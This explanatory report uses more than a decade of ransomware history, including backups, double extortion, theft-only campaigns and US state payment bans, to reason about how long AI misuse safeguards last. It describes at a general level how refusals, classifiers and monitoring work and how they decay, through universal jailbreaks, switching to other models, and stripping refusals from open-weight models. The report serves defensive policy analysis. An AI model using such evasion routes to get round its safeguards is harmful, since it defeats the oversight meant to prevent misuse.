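# How attackers adapt to defenses: what ransomware suggests about how long AI misuse safeguards last

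## How ransomware works, and how AI companies try to prevent misuse

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organization's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. It became a workable business in 2013, when the makers of a program called CryptoLocker combined strong encryption with payment in cryptocurrency, according to *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency. Around 2018, criminals moved from single computers to the networks of whole organizations, which could pay more. In response, organizations keep backups so they can restore their files without paying, some governments forbid certain victims to pay, and police seize or disable criminal groups' servers in operations called takedowns. Ransomware operators have adapted to all of these defenses.

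Companies that develop AI models face a newer version of the same problem. A model that can find software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker, so the companies surround their models with safeguards, and some users look for ways past them. If every defense provokes a response, how long does a safeguard delay misuse, and how much of its effect remains after attackers adapt? Ransomware can't settle that question for AI, but it offers more than a decade of moves and countermoves, many with known dates and sums of money, while AI safeguards have only a few years of history. Using that record requires knowing at which stage of an attack each defense acts, because that determines what the attacker still has when the defense works.

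### A ransomware attack, step by step

An attack begins with access to the victim's network. Attackers seldom choose a victim in advance. They scan the internet for devices with known flaws, or try stolen and common passwords, and only later pick out the organizations worth extorting. The NCSC found that a working exploit for a critical flaw usually circulates on criminal forums less than a week after the manufacturer releases a fix. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) covers the ransomware cases that Google's incident responders handled in 2025. Attackers exploited such a flaw, or probably did, in a third of those cases. Where the responders could identify how the attackers got in, 21% of intrusions began with stolen login details.

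The intruders then take over accounts with wider privileges and move from machine to machine, often using remote-administration software that the victim's own technicians might use. In about 43% of the 2025 cases, they targeted virtualization infrastructure, the layer that lets one physical machine run many servers. Most ransomware can also delete any backups it finds on the local system.

Many attackers copy a victim's files before encrypting them, then threaten to publish the copies. This combination is called double extortion, and a group called Maze made it common from late 2019. The attackers encrypt the files with one of a pair of mathematical keys and keep the other, which is the only key that can unlock them, so a victim with no usable backup has little to bargain with.

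The attackers then demand a ransom, usually with a short deadline and a link to a private negotiation page. Many groups also run a leak site, where they name victims and publish their data. Leak sites are the best public record of ransomware activity, but they are skewed because victims who pay promptly usually don't appear on them. According to Sadayappan and colleagues, some groups also invent victims or repost old ones.

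Victims pay in cryptocurrency, which the criminals still have to turn into money they can spend. Specialists do this for a fee. According to the FDIC OIG, the inspector general's office of the US deposit insurer, the specialists split the sum into small transfers, pass it through several exchanges and, increasingly, move it between blockchains within minutes. One such service, AudiA6, was taken down in June 2026. Riehle (2026) reports in *Takedown of Major Cryptocurrency Laundering Service "AudiA6"* that investigators suspect it of having laundered more than €336 million between 2022 and 2025.

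### Who does what

Few criminals do all of this themselves. The usual arrangement is ransomware-as-a-service, in which a core group writes the software and rents it out together with the negotiation page and the leak site. Criminals called affiliates use the software to carry out attacks in return for a share of the ransom. They can break into a network themselves or buy access from an initial access broker. Brokers buy stolen logins in bulk (most cost under $100), check that they work, estimate the size of the network and the wealth of its owner, and resell the good ones for thousands of dollars.

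The split of the money shows that affiliates, who break into companies and carry out the attacks, are hard to replace. In 2023 the NCSC reported that the core group had until recently taken roughly 45%, and that this share was falling as groups competed for affiliates. *IOCTA 2026* (2026), a review of online crime by Europol, the EU police agency, reports that Qilin, a leading group of 2025, lets affiliates keep 80 to 85%. These two figures are for different groups, and Qilin's terms are among the most generous on the market, so they don't establish a trend. Still, they fit with other evidence that the software is cheap compared with skilled affiliates. The complete source code of one ransomware program, Dharma, went on sale for as little as $2,000.

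The arrangement between ransomware groups and their affiliates is also loose. After an attack on Royal Mail, the British postal company, the group LockBit denied involvement until it worked out which of its affiliates was responsible. Not every group works this way. Europol distinguishes between open programs that almost anyone can join, semi-closed programs that recruit selectively, and closed groups whose members write their own malware and carry out their own attacks. Closed groups rely on fewer outside suppliers, so they leave fewer traces for investigators.

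### Where the defenses act

If backups survive a ransomware attack, the victim can use them to restore encrypted files without the attacker's key. Backups don't keep intruders out or stop them from stealing data.

Payment bans mainly aim to cut off attackers' future income. A hospital that is banned from paying still has its files locked, and the ban helps only if attackers come to expect no money from hospitals. There is some reason to think that a shortage of money would hurt ransomware groups. When the head of the Conti group left in early 2022, a wallet linked to that person held about $95 million, and the remaining members could no longer pay wages. The group disbanded for a time.

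Takedowns target infrastructure that many attacks share, mainly the leak site and the negotiation page. An affiliate whose supplier goes offline still has the stolen logins, tools and skills. *What To Do Against Ransomware?* (Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, 2024), a study of police action, matches other official measures to the stages of an attack: arrests and sanctions target the attackers themselves, freezing cryptocurrency disrupts cashing out, and free decryption tools undo the encryption.

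Backups, bans and takedowns don't address the first step of an attack, which is getting into the network. Some routine measures do, and the NCSC held that prompt software patching, decent passwords and a second login check would interrupt most attacks. Defenses that act later face an attacker who is already inside the network, may have copied the data, and has good reason to look for another way to make money from that access.

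### The layers around an AI model

Someone who wants to misuse an AI model has to get access to it, make requests and get useful answers, probably many times, and then act on those answers. Developers place safeguards at different points in this process.

AI developers' first safeguard is to limit who can use a model. They may release a new model to a small group of vetted users before anyone else, or permanently reserve the least restricted version for them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a recent example, in which two products share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields must apply to use Mythos. The weak point is the vetting. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) warns that applicants can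 fake credentials, that people change employers, and that a trustworthy organization can employ an untrustworthy person. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

A refusal is a model's trained behavior of declining a harmful request. Developers show the model examples of good responses, including refusals, and then reward the responses that human or AI judges prefer. The model learns, for example, to decline to write ransomware while still explaining how to defend against it. The main limitation, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), is that this training changes the model's surface behavior but leaves the underlying ability in place. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to use that ability anyway. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that gets past a model's safeguards on many harmful requests.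 It matters far more than a prompt that works only once, because whoever finds it can use it again or share it.

A classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as harmful. Some developers instruct a general-purpose language model to do the checking. Others train a dedicated model on labeled examples, which takes longer to build but runs faster and costs less to run. An even lighter kind of classifier, the linear probe, checks the main model's internal activity for patterns associated with harmful content. Many classifiers return a probability that the content is harmful, and the developer sets the threshold at which the system intervenes. A low threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate requests from students, doctors and security engineers. Setting the threshold is particularly difficult in cybersecurity, because a software owner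 and a thief can use the same words to ask for a program to be tested for flaws.

Developers also choose what happens after a classifier flags a request. When Anthropic released the earlier Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a weaker model answered flagged requests in Fable's place. The company said it had tuned the classifiers to be cautious, and that they flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

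Usage monitoring is a provider's review of accounts and patterns of use to detect and act on misuse. A refusal or a classifier typically deals with one exchange at a time, but a reviewer can notice an account that spends an hour asking increasingly specific questions about breaking into systems, even if no single question would have been flagged. The provider can then end the session, ban the account or, in severe cases, go to the police. Monitoring requires records, so Anthropic announced with Fable 5 that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. However, human review is slow, and customers may not want strangers reading their work.

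Developers stack these layers because they expect each to fail sometimes. Anthropic wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. On that view, a classifier only has to hold until monitoring detects the person trying to break it, so the quantity to measure is how long it holds.

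Refusals can travel with a model wherever it goes, but the other layers have to run on somebody's servers. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. Its users can switch off the classifiers and cheaply strip out the refusals, and the developer cannot repair copies that it no longer hosts, as the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains. (The institute is the British government's body for testing advanced AI.)

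### Three forms of safeguard decay

Safeguard decay is the loss of a safeguard's effect over time as misusers find ways around it or alternatives to the protected system. Developers and testers already plan for it. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* notes that a safeguard robust enough at release may not stay so as new jailbreaks appear, and it has a separate category, "maintenance safeguards", for measures that keep other safeguards working. New jailbreaks are only one cause of decay, which takes three forms.

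A safeguard is *defeated* when an attacker gets past it while keeping the same aim and tool. For example, ransomware can find and delete the backups before encrypting, and a universal jailbreak can get past a classifier.

*The misuser changes goal or target.* The obstacle remains, but the misuser switches to something it does not cover. For example, backups do not protect against theft-only extortion, in which attackers encrypt nothing and demand money to keep stolen data private. Attackers may also turn to victims who have no backups. With AI, the equivalent is a user who gives up on a closely guarded subject and asks for help with a less guarded one.

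*The misuser switches to another tool.* They keep the same aim but stop using the protected system. For example, a ransomware affiliate takes up a rival group's software after a takedown, and an AI user whose requests are refused moves to a competitor's model or an open-weight one.

These forms of adaptation sometimes overlap. Double extortion makes a backup less valuable without breaking it, which could be called either a defeat or a change of goal. The distinction is still useful because the forms require different repairs and show up in different evidence. A developer can patch a jailbreak, but patching a model won't bring back a user who has left for another one. Tests in which experts attack the safeguard will detect defeat but miss switching, so a classifier could pass every test for a year while the people it was meant to stop were working elsewhere.

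A safeguard's effect also may not decay to zero. If attackers switch to a substitute that is slower, less profitable or less damaging, the safeguard still has some effect. Delay can also help defenders. The AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the gap between when defenders know about or anticipate a dangerous capability and when malicious users can put it to practical use. How much this gap helps depends on what defenders do with it, for instance whether they fix their software before attackers can use the capability against it.

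### Why offenders move on, or stop

Criminologists faced this problem long before ransomware existed. Critics of situational crime prevention objected that if one block of flats got window locks, burglars would go next door. Situational crime prevention tries to change the circumstances of an offense rather than the character of the offender. Ronald Clarke, who gave the standard definition in 1983, wrote of measures that "reduce the opportunities for crime and increase its risks" as offenders perceive them, in a passage reproduced in Evidence-Based Policing's *Refresher*. The theory is that offenders weigh the effort and risk of a crime against its reward, so a large enough change on either side will deter some of them. Clarke and Derek Cornish later sorted 25 techniques into five groups: raising effort, raising risk, cutting reward, reducing provocations and removing excuses. The last two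 have less to do with organized extortion. Meurs and colleagues apply the scheme to ransomware: seizing a leak site mainly raises effort, arrests and sanctions raise risk, and frozen funds and free decryption tools cut reward. By the same reasoning, backups and payment bans cut reward. Most AI safeguards raise effort, while monitoring with the threat of a ban or a police report adds some risk.

Displacement occurs when an offender whose usual approach is blocked changes method, target, tool or name. POP Center's *Step 12*, from a guide to problem-oriented policing, lists five types: offenders may switch to another place, time, target, method or type of offense. The European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN, 2022) illustrates two of these with pickpockets, who may wait until a police patrol has ended or target the elderly once universities have warned their students.

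All five have plausible counterparts online. A ransomware group can pause its attacks until the police lose interest, look for victims in a country without a payment ban, target small firms instead of large ones, steal data instead of encrypting it, or move into fraud. The traditional list would count switching tools as a change of method, but with AI it needs separate attention because the replacement tool may have no safeguards at all. Ransomware groups also rebrand, meaning that the same operators return under a new group name, which rarely happens in street crime.

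How much displacement to expect depends on whether offenders will keep offending whatever stands in their way. Some people think they will, either from compulsion or because professionals need a certain income, so blocking one route only diverts them to another. The POP Center disagrees, arguing that even bank robbers can make do with less and will move only when the gains outweigh the effort and risk. Ransomware is a fair test of that argument because its operators are among the most professional criminals. The argument is harder to apply to AI misuse, because some of the people developers worry about most, such as someone trying to build a biological weapon, may not be after money and may accept effort and risk that would deter a thief.

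The theory also predicts that offenders who do move will make the easiest change available, usually to something close to what they were doing before. A defender can therefore list the easy changes in advance and watch for them. For an intruder who is already inside a company's network and finds that it has good backups, the easiest change is to copy the files.

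## Backups, and the move to stealing data

Copying files became worthwhile for attackers once backups had made decryption keys less valuable to victims. A victim that buys a key is paying to regain the use of files still on its own machines. The key is worth, at most, what the victim would lose without it: the cost of rebuilding its systems, the business lost in the meantime, and any files that nobody can recreate. A complete, recent backup prevents most of that loss.

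A decryption key may still be worth paying for, because restoring can be slow and expensive. Baltimore refused to pay $80,000 and then faced $18 million in repairs, new hardware and lost revenue, according to Check Point Research's *Ransomware Evolved* (2020). Many companies also don't know how long restoring will take, and some consider paying to get back to work sooner.

In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues measured how much backups matter. They combined attacks that companies reported to the Dutch police between 2019 and 2022 with cases from an incident response firm, a company that victims hire to investigate attacks and help with recovery. For 391 of these victims, they knew both the state of the backups and whether the victim decided to pay.

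| State of the victim's backups | Victims | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|
| No backups | 104 | 27% |
| Backups, but nothing recoverable | 78 | 58% |
| Partly recoverable | 87 | 28% |
| Fully recoverable | 122 | 11% |

Victims with useless backups paid 58% of the time, twice as often as victims with none. The researchers suggest that companies with valuable data are more likely to keep backups, so losing them hurts more. After they adjusted for revenue, insurance and other differences between victims, this gap was no longer statistically significant, but the effect of fully recoverable backups remained very large. GÉANT's *University of Twente maps decision making process for ransomware victims* describes victims with recoverable backups as "27.4 times less likely to pay", which is too strong because the figure is an adjusted ratio of odds (payers divided by non-payers). The raw shares of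 victims who paid differ by a factor of about two and a half.

### Destroying the backups first

An attacker who wants to sell a decryption key has a reason to look for the backups before encrypting anything. Attackers were already often defeating backups when the Dutch records began. Of the 287 victims in the table who had backups, only 43% could restore everything, and 27% could restore nothing. Attackers did not cause every failed restoration, but in a later paper on the same cases, the researchers define unrecoverable backups as ones the attack made unusable.

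Attackers still use this method. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes them tampering with backup systems or deleting them to increase the pressure to pay. Coveware is an American incident response firm that also negotiates with extortionists, and its quarterly reports are the main source for much of what follows. It is owned by Veeam, which sells data-recovery products, so it has a commercial interest in people believing that good backups make ransoms unnecessary.

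The fix is to keep copies that an intruder can't reach or alter, either offline or in a format that nobody can overwrite. A yearly survey commissioned by the security company Sophos gives some evidence of how well backups have worked over time. It asks ransomware victims whose data was encrypted how they got it back. In the 2020 edition, 56% had used backups. The share reached 73% in 2022, fell to 54% in 2025 and recovered to 66% in Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026). Backups have worked for between half and three quarters of these victims, and the share has not fallen steadily despite seven years of attackers deleting backups.

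### Maze and double extortion

Coveware's *The Marriage of Data Exfiltration and Ransomware* estimates that before the last quarter of 2019, attackers stole data in fewer than 5% of the extortion cases that companies faced. Data theft was a separate business, in which thieves usually tried to sell the data before approaching the victim. Publicizing a leak took work because journalists mostly declined to help.

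In November 2019 the Maze group attacked Allied Universal, a large American security staffing company, and demanded 300 bitcoin, then about $2.3 million. The company refused. Maze published a sample of its files, including contracts and medical records, and threatened to use the stolen material for a spam campaign in the company's name. It later posted what it claimed was 10% of the data and raised its demand by 50%. Soon Maze had its own web page for naming victims who would not pay, which gave it a way to publicize its attacks.

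Maze may not have been the first group to think of threatening to release stolen data. DoppelPaymer had begun operating in the summer of 2019, and an early version of its payment page included this threat, which the attackers could switch on or off for each victim. Coveware suspected that they were testing whether the threat made more victims pay. By December, every DoppelPaymer attack included it.

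Other groups quickly copied Maze. In early December the group behind Sodinokibi, also known as REvil, announced on a forum that it would do the same. On New Year's Eve it attacked the currency exchange company Travelex, took 5 gigabytes of customer data and demanded $6 million. By mid-April 2020, five months after the Allied Universal leak, Check Point Research listed Clop and Nemty among the groups using the tactic. The tactic did not depend on Maze, which invented it. Rapid7, a security company, counted 94 publicly reported cases of double extortion between April and December 2020, and Maze accounted for 30% of them. Maze shut down that November, but in 2021 even more groups used the tactic, including 16 that were new to Rapid7's count.

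Five months is fast, but the change was easy to make. The intruders were already inside the network, and they needed almost no new software to copy files before encrypting them. The web page was the only new component, and any group could see how Maze's worked.

Backups had let some victims avoid paying, and the Dutch data suggest that stealing data led to larger ransoms without clearly making victims more likely to pay. Meurs and colleagues analyzed separately whether victims paid and how much they paid. Their abstract puts ransoms at 5.5 times larger when attackers had stolen data, although the regression in the body of the paper gives 4.4 times. The raw averages are further apart, at about €1.2 million with theft and €89,000 without, because they don't adjust for differences in revenue and insurance. Theft had no significant effect on whether victims paid. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*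 (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the same attacks with a longer model of the negotiation and also found no significant effect.

On this evidence, double extortion mostly got more money out of people who would have paid anyway. But thirteen victims in the Dutch sample paid although they could restore everything, and together they paid €19.7 million, 39% of all the ransom money in the study. One or two huge payments could account for that share. The obvious explanation is that these victims paid to keep stolen data from being published, though the study does not give each victim's reasons. *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from the related police and response-firm files that fits this explanation, in which a victim with backups paid only to keep customers' data from being published.

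The same paper describes an even easier adaptation, which is to add a paragraph to the ransom note claiming a theft that never happened. In about half of the cases, the researchers could not establish even with hindsight whether data had left the network, so a victim in the first days of an attack can hardly be sure. Victims don't always pay, however, even when the theft is real. To prove that it was serious, one group sent a victim a list of the files it had taken, but the victim decided that the files weren't important and refused to pay.

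### Theft without encryption

Some attackers reasoned that if the threat to publish stolen data could bring in money, they might not need encryption. Encrypting a whole network takes skilled labor and a lot of processing, which can set off alarms, and the group then has to supply a working decryption tool. By contrast, attackers can copy files with ordinary transfer software that blends in with normal traffic.

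The group Clop used this theft-only extortion on the largest scale. It would buy an unpublished flaw in a product that many companies use to transfer or store files, break into as many installations as possible before anyone noticed, and extort each affected organization separately. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* tracks the results across five campaigns.

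| Campaign | Organizations affected | Estimated share who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Accellion, early 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% |
| GoAnywhere, March 2023 | 100 to 150 | About 20% |
| MOVEit, mid-2023 | 2,000 to 3,000, directly or indirectly | About 2.5% |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None among Coveware's cases |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | No estimate | Among the lowest of the five |

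These figures are estimates by Coveware, which saw only its own clients. "None" in the Cleo row means only that Coveware recorded no payment, so some victims may have paid. The MOVEit total also includes organizations that Clop affected only indirectly, for instance through a supplier, and they may have had less reason to pay than the direct victims of the earlier attacks. That probably explains part of the fall from 20% to 2.5% within a few months, which is too quick for company boards worldwide to have changed their attitude to paying.

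A falling payment rate also doesn't necessarily mean falling income. If the estimates are roughly right, 25 or more organizations paid after Accellion, 20 to 30 after GoAnywhere, and 50 to 75 after MOVEit. So MOVEit may have produced the most payers of the three, even though its rate in the right-hand column looks like a collapse. Clop had made up for a lower rate with more victims. That stopped working with Cleo, where Coveware knew of no payments from the several hundred affected organizations.

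Other groups were no more successful with the same approach. Attackers stole data from customers of the cloud company Snowflake in 2024 and from customer-management systems in 2025. The thefts affected companies all over the world, but few of those companies paid.

### Why victims stopped paying for silence

A victim who buys a decryption key can test it within minutes, but one who pays to have stolen data deleted has only the attacker's word that it is gone. In December 2019 or shortly after, when double extortion was only weeks old, Coveware predicted that the tactic would fail in the long term, partly because a company must notify customers and regulators once data is stolen, whether or not anyone publishes it. Paying therefore does not let the company escape the consequences. Coveware also thought that public shaming would make victims angry and stubborn instead of obedient.

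The bet looks good today, but it took years to work. In 2021 many victims could not work out what had been stolen, the rules on reporting breaches were still settling, and paying seemed a practical way to end the problem. Coveware offers several explanations for what changed, and the Clop campaigns allow a limited test of them. Many MOVEit victims could reconstruct which files the thieves had copied, and the data taken through Cleo was not very sensitive. Neither explanation works for Oracle, where victims generally couldn't tell what had been taken and the systems held commercially sensitive records. Those conditions were nearly ideal for extortion, much like 2021, yet the victims still mostly declined even to open a conversation. This is the best evidence in the series that victims had learned something, with help from lawyers and response firms who now start by assuming that nobody will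 pay.

Experience with earlier payments supported that advice. When police seized the LockBit group's servers in 2024, they found data that victims had paid to have deleted. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue, and somebody reportedly paid for their deletion. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* recounts that a different criminal group turned out to have samples of the data and the names of the affected customers. Large companies had also begun to see the same records stolen more than once in a year from different suppliers, so paying to have one copy deleted does little good.

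The rate of repeat extortion is less certain than these stories imply. Meurs and colleagues found that nine of the 119 paying victims in the Dutch files faced a further demand after paying. Most of these demands arose from disputes over how many servers the first payment had covered, and none concerned stolen data that the attackers had failed to delete. Attackers failed to supply any decryption key in only three cases, and in eight more the key was at first faulty or incomplete. The records end in 2022, and Coveware warns in *Patch management goes from hard, to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) that repeat extortion over the same data can take months or even a year to appear, so a study of this kind could miss some of it. But the argument against paying for silence holds even if criminals usually keep their word, because the victim can't check and most of the legal and commercial damage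 follows anyway.

As fewer victims paid, some attackers began targeting individuals within the organizations. Ransomware groups had already hired call centers to harass victims. By late 2025, according to Coveware, executives whose companies negotiated risked swatting, in which someone makes a false emergency call to send armed police to a person's home. Attackers may also send a sample of the stolen data to a victim's clients before approaching the victim, so that the clients demand a settlement. These tactics may not help the attackers. Coveware lists the danger to executives among the reasons for not answering a ransom note at all, so the harassment may have led some victims to refuse to negotiate.

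Attackers began to target employees for access as well as for pressure. In 2025 a member of the Medusa group offered a BBC employee 15% of a future ransom, and later 25%, for the use of a work computer. The second-quarter edition of Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) describes criminals who posed as IT staff, walked into law offices and copied files from the computers there.

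### The predicted return to encryption

If stealing data no longer paid but encryption still disrupted victims, the easiest change for attackers would be to return to encryption. In its report on the last quarter of 2025, Coveware predicted that they would do so because encryption gave them more leverage, and that they would also look for other ways to make money from access to networks and cut their overheads. Akira and Qilin, the two groups with the most cases that quarter, relied mainly on encryption, while the next four only stole data.

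The quarter's payment rates fit the prediction less well. About 25% of theft-only victims paid, compared with about 20% of all victims. If both rates cover the same cases, victims of encryption must have paid less often than victims of theft alone, the opposite of the prediction. But one quarter is weak evidence, and the theft-only rate varies (it had been 19% in the previous quarter). The size of the payments supported Coveware's argument better, because the largest settlements came from victims who could not get their operations running any other way.

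This can be tested with Coveware's 2026 reports, which record how often the company's responders see "impact", a category that covers encryption, interrupted services and damage to a victim's means of recovery. Impact rose from 41% of cases at the end of 2025 to 58% in the first quarter of 2026. The first-quarter edition of Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) stated that many attackers were giving up low-yield methods for disruption. In the second quarter, however, impact fell back to 42% of cases, while theft appeared in 76%.

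The measure is poor because rebuilding a damaged system often destroys the evidence. In the third quarter of 2025, responders observed impact in 47% of cases, although Coveware could confirm encryption in nearly nine out of ten. A swing of 16 or 17 points could therefore reflect better or worse records. Coveware advised treating the first-quarter ranking as directional only.

Coveware's October report, *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), is harder to reconcile with a return to encryption. It describes a "decisive shift" in the third quarter toward extortion based purely on stolen data. Leaked chat logs show that the Silent Ransom Group, which mainly attacks law firms, had largely abandoned encryption. The report still anticipates that some groups may return to simpler, disruptive tactics in the future. At least among Coveware's clients, that return had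 not happened three quarters after the quarter that prompted the prediction.

Stealing data without encrypting it can be profitable even when many victims refuse to pay, because it is cheap to run. A group needs no encryption software and no working decryption tool. Returning to encryption would also be difficult, because ransomware groups have lost many of their skilled developers. Coveware's *The organizational structure of ransomware threat actor groups is evolving* (2025) reports that decryption tools were worse than they had ever been, which gives victims of encryption another reason to refuse.

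The attackers also found better targets in law firms, which have more reason than most companies to pay for silence because their files contain clients' secrets. In the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of theft-only victims paid, a record low, and the median payment across all of Coveware's cases halved to $150,000. But the average payment nearly tripled to almost $1.9 million, largely because of a few very big payments in Silent Ransom's campaign. The October leak may make these victims less willing to pay too, since the chat logs named several who had paid to keep their breaches private.

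In Sophos's 2026 survey, by contrast, attackers encrypted data in 56% of attacks, up from 50% a year earlier, and extortion without encryption fell from 6% to 2%. Respondents answered between January and March about the previous twelve months, so most of the attacks happened before Coveware made its prediction, and the survey can't show whether the prediction was right. The results do suggest that theft-only extortion never became the main form of attack among the mid-sized organizations that Sophos surveys. Some of the difference may also arise because a company whose files were copied but not encrypted may not call the attack "ransomware".

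### Which payment rate to believe

Published figures for 2025 and 2026 put the share of extorted victims who pay anywhere from 15% to 48%, even though this payment rate ought to be the simplest measure of whether backups and refusals are hurting the attackers.

| Source | Whose payments | Earlier figures | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veeam, from Coveware's data | Clients of one response firm, all kinds of extortion | 36% (Q2 2024), 25% (Q4 2024) | 20% (Q4 2025), 23% (Q1 2026), 19% (Q2 2026) |
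| Coveware, theft-only cases | Clients whose data attackers stole but did not encrypt | 19% (Q3 2025), about 25% (Q4 2025) | 15% (Q2 2026) |
| Chainalysis | Victims whose payments can be traced on blockchains | – | 28% (2025) |
| Sophos | Surveyed organizations whose data attackers encrypted | 26% (2020), 56% (2024) | 48% (2026) |

Coveware's series is the longest and has fallen the furthest, though its starting point is uncertain. Veeam gives 77% for 2019. Briefly's *No one pays ransomware demands anymore* cites a Coveware figure of around 85% for the same year and calls it the highest point, so 85% may be a peak quarter and 77% the average for the year. Either way, the share had dropped by roughly three quarters by late 2025. It rose slightly in the third quarter of 2026, within its usual range.

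Veeam warns that these figures cover only the cases Coveware handled, which are not a representative sample. The Dutch study suggests how much this can matter. In samples from roughly the same years, 21% of victims known only to the police paid, compared with 52% of those known only to the response firm. Victims in serious trouble are more likely to call in professionals, who can also help arrange a payment. Coveware's clients may therefore be unusual, and the kind of company that calls Coveware may have changed since 2019. A growing share of theft-only cases would also change the overall payment rate, even if victims of encryption behaved as before.

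The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimates the payment rate by tracing cryptocurrency payments to the criminals. It put the rate for 2025 at 28%, a record low, while the number of attacks claimed by ransomware groups grew by half, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Chainalysis keeps finding payments after it publishes, and expected its 2025 total to grow by about a tenth, so the rate may rise too. Claimed attacks are also an unreliable basis for the calculation, because leak sites omit some attacks and invent others.

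Sophos has the highest figure because it starts from a much narrower group. Its 48% is the share of victims with encrypted data who got it back by paying, so it excludes attacks that defenders stopped before encryption. The 48% who paid and the 66% who used backups add up to more than 100% because respondents could give more than one answer, and some did both. The question covers only data recovery, so the figure also excludes payments made solely to keep stolen data from being published.

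More troublingly, the two sources disagree about the trend. Sophos' payment rate more than doubled between 2020 and 2024, while Coveware's fell. Much of this may be because Sophos' rate covers only organizations whose data was encrypted. As defenders get better at stopping attacks early, those organizations are increasingly the badly prepared ones, which are more likely to have to pay. Multiplying Sophos' payment rate by the share of attacks that ended in encryption roughly corrects for this. By that calculation, about 35% of all attacked organizations paid to recover data in the 2023 survey, 39% in 2024, 25% in 2025 and 27% in 2026. That looks more like Coveware's decline, although it counts organizations that stopped the attack and may never have received a demand. Among those that suffered encryption, or extortion without encryption, the 2026 rate is about 46%.

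The sources support a fall in the share of victims who pay, at least since 2024, but they don't support a single figure for the current share. Comparing 85% from one source with 28% from another would mix a change over time with a change in who is being counted. It is also hard to say how much of the fall is due to backups. Chainalysis credits both better incident response and regulatory scrutiny, which has made paying a ransom a legal risk.

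## Payment bans and sanctions

Some governments have gone beyond making ransom payments legally risky and have banned certain victims from paying. The argument for a ban is that paying can help one victim while harming others. A hospital that pays may reopen sooner, but its payment funds further attacks and shows criminals that hospitals pay. A ban requires every victim it covers to refuse, including those that would otherwise have paid.

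An attacker's expected profit from a victim is roughly *pR − c*, where *p* is the chance that the victim pays, *R* is the ransom and *c* is the cost of the attack. A payment ban is meant to lower *p* until attacks are unprofitable. It protects the victims it covers only if they obey it, attackers can identify them, and attackers choose their targets with some care. Attackers who can't tell which victims are covered will estimate *p* from the average victim. If attackers hit any network they can get into, a ban may still reduce their income, but covered victims such as hospitals will still lose files.

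### The American state bans

North Carolina was the first US state to ban ransom payments. Its legislature passed the ban in the state budget of November 18, 2021, according to Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles. The ban covers all three branches of state government, the University of North Carolina, cities, counties, school districts and community colleges. These bodies may not pay or communicate with an attacker and must instead consult the state's Department of Information Technology. Rob Main, the state's chief risk officer, said in The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments* (2022) that there were no exceptions.

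Legislators expected attackers to lose interest in public bodies that could not even negotiate. But victims who talk to attackers don't always pay, and they can learn useful information by talking. In one of the Dutch cases described earlier, the victim refused to pay after seeing the attackers' list of stolen files, which a North Carolina county isn't allowed to ask for.

The payment ban in the North Carolina General Assembly's *Various Technology Regulations* applies to attackers who encrypt data and then offer to decrypt it for a ransom. Read literally, it does not stop a county from paying thieves who steal data without encrypting it. Clop was already extorting organizations this way months before the law passed. The section containing the ban sets no penalty for paying.

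Florida's ban took effect on July 1, 2022. Under the Florida Senate's *Ransomware incident compliance* (2023), a state agency, county or municipality "may not pay or otherwise comply with a ransom demand." Florida does not forbid communication, and it defines a ransomware incident broadly, as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery notes in *Ransomware*. The ban's main gap is that it leaves out schools. A lawyer quoted in StateScoop's *Time will tell if states' ransomware payment bans curb threat* defended the omission, arguing that no school should have to rebuild all its systems. A Texas school district had paid nearly $550,000 the previous summer to decrypt its systems and keep student and staff data private. The payment shows how much schools stand to lose, but it also gives attackers a reason to extort them.

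Few other states have followed. Tennessee also restricts payments by public bodies, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2024). SecurityInfoWatch's *Ohio mandates local governments get public approval before paying ransomware* reports that Ohio planned a ban but settled for requiring local governments to approve any payment in a public meeting.

### What the counts of attacks can show

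No available count isolates the effect of either ban. In *Ransomware attacks on US government organizations have cost over $1.09 billion*, the research website Comparitech counted six attacks on government bodies in North Carolina in 2019, three in 2020, one each in 2021 and 2022, and two each in 2023 and 2024. The count had already fallen to one in 2021, and the ban passed only in the middle of that November. Attacks on government bodies across the United States also fell by 40% in 2021, from 90 to 54, by Comparitech's count. The later rise in North Carolina can be explained by the growth in attacks worldwide, which increased by 77% in 2023 and another 15% in 2024, according to *Worldwide Ransomware 2024*, by the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies.

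The state's own figures are much higher. Government Technology's *Experts Remain Divided on N.C. Ransomware Payment Ban* (2022) reports that ransomware hit ten public bodies in North Carolina in the first half of 2022: two cities, two counties, two school districts, three colleges and a state agency. That was a faster pace than in 2020, the peak year, when the state recorded 17 incidents. Even without the schools and colleges, the state knew of five attacks in half a year, while Comparitech found one in the whole year, so most attacks evidently never became public.

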